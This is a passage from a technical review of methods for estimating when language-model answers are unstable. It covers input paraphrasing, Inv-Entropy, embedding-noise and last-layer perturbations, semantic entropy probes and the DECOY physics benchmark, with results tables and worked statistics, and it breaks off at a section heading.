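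A more recent comparison found a much smaller advantage for SPUQ. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested each method on four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with five runs per question. Averaged over three benchmarks, SPUQ had an AUROC of 0.776 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.761 for semantic entropy.

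SPUQ also runs each copy only once, so it can't separate the effect of wording from chance. A single answer always has an entropy of zero, so the formula above would attribute all the disagreement to the wording.

### Inv-Entropy

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, start with a mathematical argument for altering the input. Let $f^*$ be the true function from questions to answers and $\hat f$ the model's version of it, and treat both as smooth functions with a single number as output. Now move the input a small random distance of typical size $\sigma$, but only in directions in which $f^*$ stays constant. Then, approximately,

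$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f(x')\big] \approx \|\nabla \hat f(x)\|^2 \sin^2\theta$$

where $x'$ is the altered input, $\nabla \hat f(x)$ is the slope of the model's function at $x$, and $\theta$ is the angle between the directions in which the two functions rise fastest.

The test is like comparing a model's map with a correct one. A hiker who follows a contour line on the correct map stays at the same height, so if the height changes along that path on the model's map, the model's contours must be wrong. But a map can pass this test and still be wrong. If the model's map shows every point 100 meters too high, which is the equivalent of a stable error, its contours are all in the right place and the test detects nothing.

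#### The inverse model

The method itself uses ten versions of a question (the original and nine paraphrases) and runs each five times, for a total of 50 runs. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the similarity between every pair of questions and divides each row of the resulting table by its sum. This gives a matrix $P_x$, whose rows can serve as probabilities.
2. It picks one of the five answers to each question at random and builds a matrix $P_y$ from the similarities between these answers in the same way.
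3. It multiplies the two matrices. Song and colleagues interpret entry $(j,i)$ of $P_yP_x$ as $P(x_i \mid y_j)$, the probability that answer $j$ came from question $i$. The model is "inverse" because it goes from answers back to questions.
4. It computes the score $-\sum_i P(x_i \mid y_i)\log P(x_i \mid y_i)$.
5. It repeats the random choice of answers 30 times and averages the scores.

Each term comes from a different distribution, so the probabilities needn't add up to 1 and the result isn't an entropy in the usual sense. Suppose all ten questions are equally similar to one another. If all ten answers are identical, each probability is 0.1 and the score is 2.30. If the answers have nothing in common, the score is 2.43 when the similarity between questions is 0.9 and 3.10 when it is 0.5. If the questions were identical, the score would be 2.30 whatever the answers were. The method therefore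 needs varied questions to produce a clear signal.

#### The search for perturbations

Song and colleagues also propose a genetic algorithm, called GAAP, to find more varied questions. It begins by deleting one keyword at a time or replacing it with a synonym or a broader or narrower term from a dictionary database. It then selects versions at random, favoring those most similar to the original, splices pieces of them together and changes more words. It repeats this until every version's similarity to the original is below 0.7 or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. The final set includes versions from early and late rounds, so some are close to the original and others are far from it.

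GAAP improved AUROC over ordinary paraphrasing on all three benchmarks where Song and colleagues compared the two. But some of its rewritten questions differ in meaning from the originals. For a question about which golfer won both the British and US Open championships in 1982, GAAP's versions included "Which driver..." and "Which medalist...", and one replaced "championships" with "triple_crown". A model may be right to change its answer to such a question. GAAP may therefore help to predict errors, but it doesn't measure sensitivity as defined here, which requires that the correct answer stay the same.

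#### Results

The main comparison used ordinary paraphrases and an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. The "best rival" is whichever of seven earlier methods did best on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Semantic entropy | Best rival | Inv-Entropy, one run per version | Inv-Entropy, five runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.579 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.788 |
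| SciQ | 0.679 | 0.726 | 0.720 | 0.740 |
| Natural Questions | 0.661 | 0.675 | 0.659 | 0.703 |
| MMLU | 0.518 | 0.648 | 0.604 | 0.780 |
| GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.678 | 0.677 | 0.695 |

The full method came first on every benchmark, but each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and only the lead on MMLU is large compared with that. With one run per version, Inv-Entropy beat the best rival only on TriviaQA, so much of its advantage depended on the extra runs. The comparison also seems unfair to at least one rival. Kernel Language Entropy scored between 0.333 and 0.360 on all five benchmarks, which is far worse than guessing and suggests that its scores had the wrong sign. It averaged 0.781 in Wang and Zhang's comparison.

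Inv-Entropy did worse in that comparison, averaging 0.756, slightly below semantic entropy. But Wang and Zhang ran it only five times, a tenth of the original number, and used a different model to compute similarities. Their results show that it has no clear advantage with few runs, but they don't show how it would perform on newer models with all 50.

### How strong should the change be?

If the change to the input is too weak, the system detects no sensitivity. Gao and colleagues compared paraphrases with meaningless tokens and altered system messages, and paraphrases gave the best calibration in more than half of their tests. Cox and colleagues also found that paraphrases, the strongest of the three changes, gave the greatest improvement. If the change is too strong, the copies become different questions, as with GAAP's "driver", and disagreement between the answers no longer indicates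 a fault.

How strongly a system should alter its input also depends on the question. "Will Jay-Z turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" can safely be reworded as "Is it possible that Jay-Z will turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" because the correct answer to both is yes. Rewording "Will it rain tomorrow?" in the same way, as "Is it possible that it will rain tomorrow?", can change the correct answer.

The kind of change matters too. Judging by Zhu and colleagues' results, a system that tested itself only with fillers such as "um" could look robust and still fail when users mistyped. The most useful changes to test are those the system will encounter in use, such as typos if people type their questions or changes of exposure if it reads photographs. Engineers with access to the network can also perturb its embeddings instead of the words. A technique called randomized smoothing uses random noise of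 a known strength to obtain mathematical guarantees.

### How to check the meaning, and how the check fails

The system has to confirm that the altered copies of a question all mean the same thing, and then decide which answers agree. Yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers need only a direct comparison. Longer answers need a judge, usually an entailment model, an embedding model or another language model.

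Errors in checking paraphrases add up as a system uses more of them. Suppose each of nine paraphrases has a 95 percent chance of being valid, which is roughly how often annotators agreed with Faghih and colleagues' filter. If the errors are independent, all nine are valid 63 percent of the time (0.95⁹). For more than a third of questions, at least one paraphrase would change the question's meaning, and a rule that flags any disagreement could raise a false alarm.

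When a system compares answers, it can report a flip that didn't happen or miss a real one. It may miss one because an embedding model can rate two answers as almost identical when they differ in one crucial detail, such as a date or the last letter of "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D". Wang and Zhang suggest that this is one reason methods that use entailment tend to beat those that use embeddings, although the difference was only about one or two points of AUROC (on a scale of 100).

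Requiring entailment in both directions can be too strict. "Paris, in northern France" entails "Paris", but "Paris" doesn't entail "in northern France", so the two answers may end up in separate clusters and count as a disagreement. Some newer methods avoid clusters and use the degree of entailment between each pair of answers, so answers with overlapping meanings count as partly agreeing.

More answers can partly make up for a weak judge. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) proves that, with a weak judge and $K$ possible meanings, the number of answers must grow faster than $\Delta^{-(2K-2)/K}$ for the estimated entropy to become accurate, where $\Delta$ describes how well the judge tells matching pairs from different ones. With four meanings, halving $\Delta$ raises this minimum by a factor of about 2.8. The result assumes that the judge's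 error rates are known, which is rarely true, and that they are the same for every meaning, whereas a real judge may find some meanings harder to tell apart than others. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) shows that such differences between meanings change how fast the estimate can improve.

### How many copies are enough?

Suppose the system tries ten copies and the answer never flips. Let $p$ be the chance that a new copy of the same kind would flip it. If the copies are independent, the chance of seeing no flip in ten is $(1-p)^{10}$. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

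$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

So ten copies without a flip are still compatible with a true flip rate of about 26 percent. The limit falls slowly as the number of copies grows:

| Copies without a flip | Highest flip rate still plausible (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 30 | 9.5 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
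| 299 | 1 percent |

For large numbers, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of copies.

This is an upper limit. Most answers that stay the same across ten copies are probably much more stable than this limit suggests, since even for MedGemma 4B a single paraphrase changed the answer only about 5 percent of the time. But the calculation may also be too optimistic, because a language model that writes nine paraphrases in one reply may produce similar sentences, which provide less information than nine independent ones would.

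It is easier to find an altered copy of the input that changes the system's answer than to rule out that one exists. If half of all altered copies would change the answer, a test of five will include at least one that does 97 percent of the time. If only one in ten would, the chance falls to 41 percent with five copies and 65 percent with ten.

Entropy scores have a related problem, because a small sample misses rare answers. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had a model write formal specifications for 161 programming tasks and measured the entropy of their meanings. The average rose from 1.44 bits with five attempts to 2.84 with 30 and 3.17 with 50. Five attempts can yield at most 2.32 bits, even if all of them differ. An operator who sets a threshold using five attempts therefore has to set a new one before switching to 30.

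### Getting by with fewer runs

A system that tries ten altered copies of its input must generate about eleven answers instead of one, as well as write the paraphrases and compare the answers. With Inv-Entropy's 50 runs, comparing every pair of answers in both directions would take 2,450 checks, though a small model can do these with little computation. Gao and colleagues note that the runs can happen in parallel, so the user needn't wait much longer, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

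A system can reduce the number of runs it needs by using them on new paraphrases of a question instead of repeats. Cox and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a fixed number of runs per question and varied how they divided the runs between paraphrases and repeats. They scored each question by the total variance of the answers' embeddings. The table shows the AUROC for using this score to tell right answers from wrong ones.

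| Total runs | Paraphrases × runs of each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 | 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 12 | 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 12 | 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Six paraphrases run once each predicted errors slightly better than twelve runs of a single wording. This advantage also appeared with the chat version of Llama 2 but was almost absent with the base version. An operator who wants to separate the effect of wording from chance still needs to run each paraphrase at least twice, so the design that predicts errors with the fewest runs isn't the best one for finding their cause.

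Running each paraphrase more than twice may help little. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments on TriviaQA, going from two runs to six tripled the computation but raised the AUROC only from 0.812 to 0.820. For SPUQ, the improvement leveled off at about five copies. These results concern how well errors can be predicted on average, so the limit on what five copies can establish about one particular answer still applies.

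Better statistical estimates of entropy also help. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects the entropy for meanings that haven't appeared yet, but the correction can be far too large when a very rare meaning appears early. *SENECA* (2026) estimates the total probability of the unseen answers and uses this to adjust the entropy. In simulations with 72 distributions, it was more accurate than existing estimators when samples were small.

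If a single flip is enough to raise a flag, the system can also stop at the first one. When half of all copies would flip the answer, the first flip comes after two copies on average. Stable answers still require the full number of copies, and most answers are stable, so the saving on ordinary traffic is modest.

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies less on the generated text. The method trains a small model to make predictions from the language model's internal activations and combines these predictions across paraphrases. This requires access to the activations, which providers of commercial models usually don't give their customers.

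## Can sensitivity be read from the model's internal state?

Sensitivity can be read from the model's internal state to some extent. In open models, a small classifier given only the activations from one run can predict fairly well which questions make the model unstable. But customers of commercial models rarely have access to the activations, and the classifier may not do better than simpler measures of uncertainty.

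The main reason to read sensitivity from the model's internal state is to save computation. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. That may be too much for a service that handles millions of questions, and a robot may not have time to wait. A measure that needs only one run would remove nearly all of the extra computation.

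### Gradients

The oldest approach uses calculus. Let $f(x)$ be the system's output for input $x$, for example the log-odds of "yes". For a small change $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in the input. A single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, computes the whole gradient. One can then predict the effect of any small change without running the model again. If each input number receives independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the output varies with a standard deviation of about $\sigma\|\nabla f(x)\|$, where $\|\nabla f(x)\|$ is the gradient's length. For example, if the length is 5 and $\sigma$ is 0.01, the output's standard deviation is about 0.05. If the output is a log-odds of 2 and the gradient's length is still 5, the nearest input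 that flips the answer is roughly 2/5 = 0.4 away.

This approximation fails for larger changes because the function's slope can change away from the point where it was measured. Suppose a change of size $t$ turns the log-odds of "yes" from 10 into $10-20t$. At $t=0$ the probability of "yes" is 0.99995, so close to 1 that the probability curve is almost flat. The gradient there predicts that a change of size 1 will lower the probability by 0.0009, but it actually falls to 0.00005 and the answer flips. Using the gradient of the log-odds avoids this error because the log-odds are linear in $t$, but the layers of a real network also introduce nonlinearity that no choice of output scale can remove.

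A second difficulty is that text changes in discrete steps. The gradient with respect to a token's embedding describes the effect of tiny changes to that embedding, but no two real sentences are a tiny distance apart. Replacing "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung" is a discrete change that also alters the number of tokens.

A large gradient doesn't always indicate a fault, because it reflects sensitivity to any small change in the input, including changes that alter the correct answer. For example, a model that reads X-rays should react strongly to the faint line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

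### Networks that estimate their own noise

Engineers who worked with sensors and images tried to build the estimate into the network. In 1994, Nix and Weigend proposed a network with two outputs, a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ that says how far off the prediction is likely to be. Kendall and Gal applied the idea to images in 2017, for tasks such as estimating the distance to every point in a picture. For a true value $y$, the training loss is

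$$L = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x)$$

The first term lets the network reduce the penalty for an error by predicting a large variance, but the second term increases with the variance. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ matches the size of the network's typical error, so the network can learn $\sigma$ without noise labels. If the error is 2, for example, the loss is 2.00 for $\sigma=1$, 1.19 for $\sigma=2$ and 1.51 for $\sigma=4$.

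The network learns how much the true values scatter around its predictions. This scatter includes the effect of sensor noise in the training data, but it doesn't measure how the output would react to a new kind of noise. The loss can also hinder training. Its gradient with respect to the prediction is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$, so an example with $\sigma=10$ has a hundredth of the influence of one with $\sigma=1$ and the same error. Seitzer and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network can therefore assign a high $\sigma$ to a difficult region and stop learning it.

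Another design is meant to detect when an input is far from the training data. An ordinary network may map a strange image to the same activations as a familiar one and classify it confidently. Designs from around 2020 limit how much each layer can stretch or squeeze distances, so that unfamiliar inputs stay apart from familiar ones, and add a final layer whose confidence falls with distance. Postels and colleagues tested several of these networks in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022). The networks detected unfamiliar images well, but their confidence was poorly calibrated when conditions shifted. Distance from the training data also doesn't measure sensitivity, since an ordinary image can lie on the boundary between two classes.

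### Adding noise to the word vectors

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, return to small changes but use them to find the weak point in a long chain of reasoning. They add tiny amounts of noise to the embeddings without changing the words. The model then recalculates the probability of each token in its finished response, given the noisy embeddings of the tokens before it.

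In one example, the model is solving a puzzle about players who swap positions. It has written that Alice is right midfielder and that she trades places with Claire, but it then writes that Claire is now left midfielder, which is wrong. The word "left" had a probability of 0.773. Under the noise, this fell to 0.696, while the probability of "right" rose from 0.222 to 0.295. Elsewhere the model began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well. Noise barely changed this probability, lowering it to 0.248. A method that looks for improbable tokens would flag the harmless "At", whereas one that looks for tokens sensitive to noise flags the incorrect "left".

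There are two versions of the score. The random version adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to all embeddings, repeats this 20 times and takes the variance $V$ of each token's log-probability. If the noise is small enough for the gradient approximation to hold, the chance that the log-probability falls by at least $c$ is about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{c}{\sqrt{V}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a drop of 0.2, the chance is 2 percent if $\sqrt V$ is 0.1 and 16 percent if it is 0.2.

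The adversarial version uses the gradient to find the direction that lowers the probability of the whole response, moves every embedding number by 0.0001 in that direction, and records how much each token's log-probability drops. This takes one backward pass and one forward pass. Because each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it, either version scores the whole response at once. Each step gets the score of its most sensitive token.

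To test the scores, Wen and colleagues collected 300 faulty responses per model from a mathematics benchmark and 300 from a logic puzzle benchmark. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each response, and human checkers agreed with it in 93.9 percent of the 180 responses they examined. The table shows the percentage of responses in which that step was among the 10 percent of steps that a method scored as most uncertain. The third column shows the best of nine baselines for each row.

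| Model and task | Least probable token | Best baseline | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, mathematics | 19 | 27 | 40 | 45 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, mathematics | 21 | 31 | 33 | 35 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 16 | 28 | 31 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, logic | 21 | 29 | 33 | 42 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, logic | 27 | 31 | 38 | 40 |
| Mistral 7B, logic | 15 | 25 | 28 | 35 |

Adversarial noise came first in every row, but each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so its lead for Qwen in mathematics could be chance. In three rows the best baseline was TokUR, which adds noise to the model's weights instead of its embeddings. Adversarial noise also did best on harder science questions with two newer models (32 and 36 percent, against 23 and 30 for the best baseline), but that test used only 100 responses per model.

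Wen and colleagues also tested instability more directly. They took responses in which every step was correct, had the model rewrite the flagged steps ten times from the same preceding text, and counted how often an error appeared. For Llama in mathematics, the riskiest step among the top 10 percent went wrong in 31 percent of rewrites on average, compared with 23 percent for the best baseline. For Qwen, the figures were 22 and 14 percent. The score can therefore find correct steps that the model might get wrong on another attempt.

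The method requires little extra compute. For responses that took Llama 12.8 seconds to write, the adversarial version added 0.28 seconds and about 3 GB of memory, and the random version added 0.90 seconds.

It is much worse at detecting factual errors. When models wrote biographies of celebrities, its AUROC for detecting false claims was 0.58 to 0.68, while a method that compared many sampled biographies reached 0.78 to 0.89. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts depend only weakly on the preceding text, so noise in that text has little effect on them. Their scores also rank steps within one response and may not be comparable between responses. An operator therefore can't use the scores alone to decide which answers to flag, but can use them to decide where to look in an answer that already seems doubtful.

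### Perturbing the last layer

CCPS, which Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, presented at the EMNLP conference, does produce a score for the whole answer. It alters the final hidden state, the list of activations from which the model calculates the probabilities of the next token. The procedure is as follows:

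1. For each token of the answer, CCPS calculates the direction in which moving the final hidden state lowers that token's probability fastest.
2. It moves the state in this direction by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units and recalculates the probabilities each time.
3. It records 75 features. They include the original entropy, the gap between the top two tokens before and after each move, and the distance at which a different token takes the lead.
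4. A small neural network turns these features into a probability that the answer is correct.

The most intuitive of these features is the distance the internal state must move before a different token takes the lead. If the top token leads by 6 units of score and each unit of movement reduces the lead by 0.5, another token takes over after 12 units of movement. In the trained classifier, a longer distance counted in favor of the answer.

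Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested CCPS on exam questions from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. They compared it mainly with LitCab, which learns a correction to the model's output scores, and Calibration-Tuning, which trains the model to judge its own answers. Averaged over all tests, CCPS reduced expected calibration error by about 55 percent and the Brier score by 21 percent relative to the strongest earlier method. The table shows the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, first for the better of LitCab and Calibration-Tuning and then for CCPS.

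| Model | MMLU, multiple choice | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | MMLU, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.771 / 0.771 | 0.636 / 0.679 | 0.709 / 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.653 / 0.816 | 0.680 / 0.740 | 0.693 / 0.666 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.782 / 0.833 | 0.601 / 0.772 | 0.682 / 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.672 / 0.828 | 0.703 / 0.778 | 0.623 / 0.664 |

The gains are large on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, and mixed on open answers of up to 30 tokens. The multiple-choice classifier has only 9,542 parameters, but training it required about 18,650 answers marked right or wrong.

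It isn't clear how much the perturbation contributes to CCPS's predictions. Twelve of the 75 features describe the unperturbed state, and one of these, the original entropy, was among the most influential. None of the baselines is a classifier trained on those twelve features alone. The perturbation also comes after all the layers that interpret the question, so it mainly shows how close the model's last calculation was to a tie. Near-ties only weakly predict whether an answer will change, as Jung and colleagues found with altered pictures. Because Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained CCPS to predict correctness, their results don't show whether a low score means that a reworded question would get a different answer.

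### Semantic entropy probes

Another way to reduce the number of runs needed for each new question is to do the repeated sampling during training. For each training question, Kossen and colleagues had a model write one answer and stored a hidden state from that run. They then sampled ten more answers, calculated their semantic entropy, and trained a probe to predict from the hidden state alone whether the entropy was high or low. The trained probe needs only one run, and a version that uses the state at the last token of the question works before the model has written anything. Training uses the model's own samples, so the correct answers don't need to be known.

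The probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. In one check, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although the probe had not been trained with such passages.

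But high scores can have a trivial cause. On a set of biomedical questions, the probe did very well even when it used the earliest layers. Many of these are yes-or-no questions, whose answers can't vary much in meaning, so Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe merely detected the form of the question.

Recognizing the form of an input can still be useful. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts companies' security scores from up to 40 checks. A prediction counted as unstable if it moved by more than 2 points out of 100 when the model could use only 18 of the checks. A classifier that used only which checks applied to a company, without any information about the model's internal state, identified the unstable predictions with an AUROC of 0.93. This task was probably easier than most because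 the perturbation removed the same checks each time.

Semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the questions resembled the training data. On new kinds of questions they did better, by 8 to 11 points of AUROC for three small models and 2 to 8 points for larger ones. They still did worse than sampling ten answers. Like semantic entropy itself, they can miss a model that changes its answer only when the question is reworded.

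### DECOY

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, trained a probe to predict sensitivity to the input itself. Their benchmark, DECOY, has 155 families of physics problems. Each family has four versions of a problem that differ in one irrelevant detail. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave that answer was 2.8 times lower with the largest floor than with the smallest.

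#### Proving that a detail is irrelevant

DECOY avoids the problem of imperfect paraphrase filters, because a computer proves that the correct answer stays the same. An algebra program solves the governing equation for the answer and checks that the symbol for the detail doesn't appear in the solution. The details are of three kinds:

- In 35 families, the detail is an unrelated quantity such as the floor area.
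- In 105 families, it has the same unit as the answer, such as the torque of a separate wrench in a question about torque.
- In 15 families, only the unit of a relevant quantity changes, for instance from 200 W to 0.2 kW. Here the program proves that the expressions are equal.

For each family, Mishra and colleagues measure

$$S = \max_{j}\left[\log p(y^* \mid x_0) - \log p(y^* \mid x_j)\right]$$

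Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $x_0$ is the first version of the problem, and $x_j$ is one of the other three versions. They feed the correct answer to the model and read off the probability the model assigns to it, so the measurement involves no random sampling. A family counts as sensitive if $S$ is at least 0.5 nats, which means the probability falls by a factor of at least 1.65. They fixed this threshold before training any probe.

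Of the 140 families in the main test, 70 (50.0 percent) were sensitive in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 (22.9 percent) in Llama-3.1-8B. Twenty-five were sensitive in both, compared with the 16 expected if sensitivity in the two models were unrelated. Sensitivity thus depends on the model as well as the problem.

Irrelevant quantities had the largest effects when their values nearly or exactly matched the answer. When the separate wrench produced 6.9 newton-meters and the correct answer was 6.928, $S$ was 10.03 nats in Qwen. A wall temperature of 18 °C in a problem whose answer was 18 newtons gave 2.30 nats. For other irrelevant quantities, closeness to the answer had little effect on $S$.

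This definition of sensitivity differs from a flip because it measures changes in the correct answer's probability, even when the model would never give that answer. In the wrench family, Qwen's four answers were 13.86, 6.84, 8 and 8, all wrong. The drop of 10 nats took the correct answer's probability from about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to 7 × 10⁻²⁵, which no user would notice. Llama answered 8 all four times, yet the family also counts as sensitive for Llama. Some of the 50 percent therefore consists of changes in confidence that users wouldn't see.

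#### The probe and its rivals

The probe uses Qwen's activations at layer 18 of 28, taken at the last token of the problem, before the model writes an answer. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 135 families, each time training on 134 and predicting the remaining one. They compared it with several predictors of the same label.

| Predictor | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | activations | 0.766 |
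| Sensitivity probe | activations | 0.760 |
| Fitted token entropy | next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Nine simple measurements combined | probabilities, length and similar | 0.705 |
| Comparing two versions of the problem | two answers | 0.668 |
| Word classifier | text of the problem | 0.651 |
| Chain-of-thought classifier | written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Agreement among samples | repeated answers | 0.537 |
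| Language-model judge | another model's opinion | 0.480 |

The entropy predictor is a classifier whose only input is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. Like the probe, it needs only one forward pass, but it doesn't need access to the model's activations. Mishra and colleagues compared the two by resampling the 135 families 10,000 times and scoring both predictors on each sample. The probe's lead of 0.033 had a 95 percent interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data don't establish which is better. The probe's score is also slightly inflated because they chose layer 18 as the best of the 28 layers they tried.

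At a practical threshold, both predictors miss most of the sensitive families. If an operator accepts false alarms on 10 percent of the stable families, the probe detects 20 of the 70 sensitive ones and entropy detects 25. The probe had the better Brier score, however, at 0.204 against 0.214 for entropy.

The headline figure also comes from activations averaged over all four versions of a problem, so it requires more than one run. A probe that used one version scored only slightly lower, at 0.747, which is the more relevant figure for anyone who wants to save runs.

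The correctness probe's score suggests that much of what these probes detect is difficulty, since a model tends to be unstable on problems it finds hard. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the sensitivity probe's performance, because its score still had an AUROC of 0.738 after Mishra and colleagues removed the part that the correctness probe could explain.

The table doesn't show that reading activations works better than altering the input. The two-version comparison uses only the model's answers, while the label depends on probabilities, so the comparison can't detect cases like the floor area, in which the answer never changed.

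#### Does the probe work on new problems?

A probe with fixed weights had an AUROC of 0.820 on 15 families written after training. But ten of these families were unit conversions, most of them sensitive, and the probe scored unit conversions higher as a group. Within each kind of detail, its AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.69, and those figures come from very few families.

Mishra and colleagues also trained the probe without one field of physics, such as thermodynamics, and tested it on that field. The AUROC was 0.750. When they shuffled the labels, which should destroy any real pattern, the average AUROC was still 0.734, so the test provides no good evidence that the probe transfers to new fields. The probe failed to transfer between kinds of detail. It scored 0.451 when trained on unrelated quantities and tested on distractors with matching units, and 0.511 when the training and test sets were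 swapped, where 0.5 is chance.

Results in other models were weaker. In Llama, the probe worked best on the input embeddings, before any processing, so it was probably responding to the words of the problem. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a similar probe reached 0.703.

The probe's confident mistakes help explain this. It tended to flag problems that resembled sensitive ones but had no number close to the answer. It had apparently learned which types of problem were risky, but not which numbers made them risky.

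#### Switching off attention heads

An attention head is a component that moves information from one token's position to another. Mishra and colleagues took 20 strongly sensitive families with matching units and switched off four heads in layer 16 of Qwen. They measured the share of the original drop in the model's confidence that disappeared, so a result of 1 means the irrelevant detail no longer lowered it.

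The average was 1.87. A value above 1 means the effect reversed, so at 1.87 a drop of 2 nats would become a rise of about 1.7. With each family capped at 1, the average was 0.97. One of the four heads produced nearly all of the effect by itself. Random changes of the same size gave 0.02, and switching off heads in a different layer gave 0.37. Accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed (70.0 to 71.3 percent), so the intervention didn't simply damage the model.

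This is good evidence that the sensitivity in these families depends on a very small part of Qwen. However, the overshoot suggests that the intervention does more than remove the distractor's influence. It also isn't a general fix, since the same heads made little difference in four of five unit-conversion families and the procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or DeepSeek.

The probe doesn't seem to detect the cause of sensitivity. When Mishra and colleagues pushed the activations of 30 stable families in the direction that the probe associates with sensitivity, only 37 percent of the families became sensitive, even at twice the normal strength. A probe can still flag sensitivity without detecting its cause, but it is then more likely to fail on problems unlike those in its training data.

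### Reading confidence before the verdict

For a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the token at which confidence is measured also matters. O'Herlihy and Català (2026) studied this in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge whether past Reddit moderation decisions followed from the site's rules. They report that the model's confidence at the final token stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 even when its classifications reversed.

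Suppose a model is equally likely to argue for or against a decision, and then gives the verdict that matches its argument with 98 percent probability. Every run ends with 98 percent confidence, but two runs disagree half the time. The uncertainty was in which side the model would argue, and it has already chosen a side by the last token.

O'Herlihy and Català therefore propose measuring uncertainty earlier. Their model fills in a form in a fixed order. It writes its reasoning, cites a rule, rates the weight of precedent, says whether the opposite decision could also be justified, and only then gives its verdict. They combine three quantities from a single run: the log-probability of the verdict, the entropy at the precedent rating, and the probability of a "yes" to the question about the opposite decision. Fitted to 19,899 decisions, the score is approximately

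$$\exp(0.63\,\lambda - 0.36\,r)$$

where $\lambda$ is the verdict's log-probability and $r$ is the probability of that "yes". If the verdict has a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.95 when $r$ is 0.1 and 0.71 when $r$ is 0.9.

These weights only partly support the proposal. The verdict token, which was supposed to be uninformative, received 63 percent of the total weight, and the entropy at the precedent rating received 1 percent. O'Herlihy and Català explain that they fitted the score to separate unjustified decisions from all others, whereas entropy mainly separates clear decisions from debatable ones. But entropy also did poorly when they tested stability directly by running the model 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases. The absolute rank correlation with instability was 0.50 for the verdict's log-probability and 0.16 for entropy. Confidence that stays within a narrow range can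 evidently still rank cases, even if its absolute value is misleading.

The early token that helped was the answer to an explicit question about the opposite decision. Asking that question is close to asking the model in words how firm its judgment is.

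## Can a model say correctly when its own answer is unstable?

Models can't yet reliably report when their own answers are unstable. Even a leading model may predict that an edit to a question won't change its answer and then change the answer nearly every time. Some models detect strong noise in their own computation, but detecting it doesn't show them whether the noise will change the answer.

Studies of self-knowledge in language models often fail to distinguish three abilities. The first is predicting that an edit would change the answer, which a model may manage just because the edit looks confusing. The second is detecting noise in its own activations, though that noise may not affect the answer. The third is knowing how much the noise lowers reliability on the question at hand, which a model would need to give a trustworthy warning that its answer is unstable.

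### Predicting a flip

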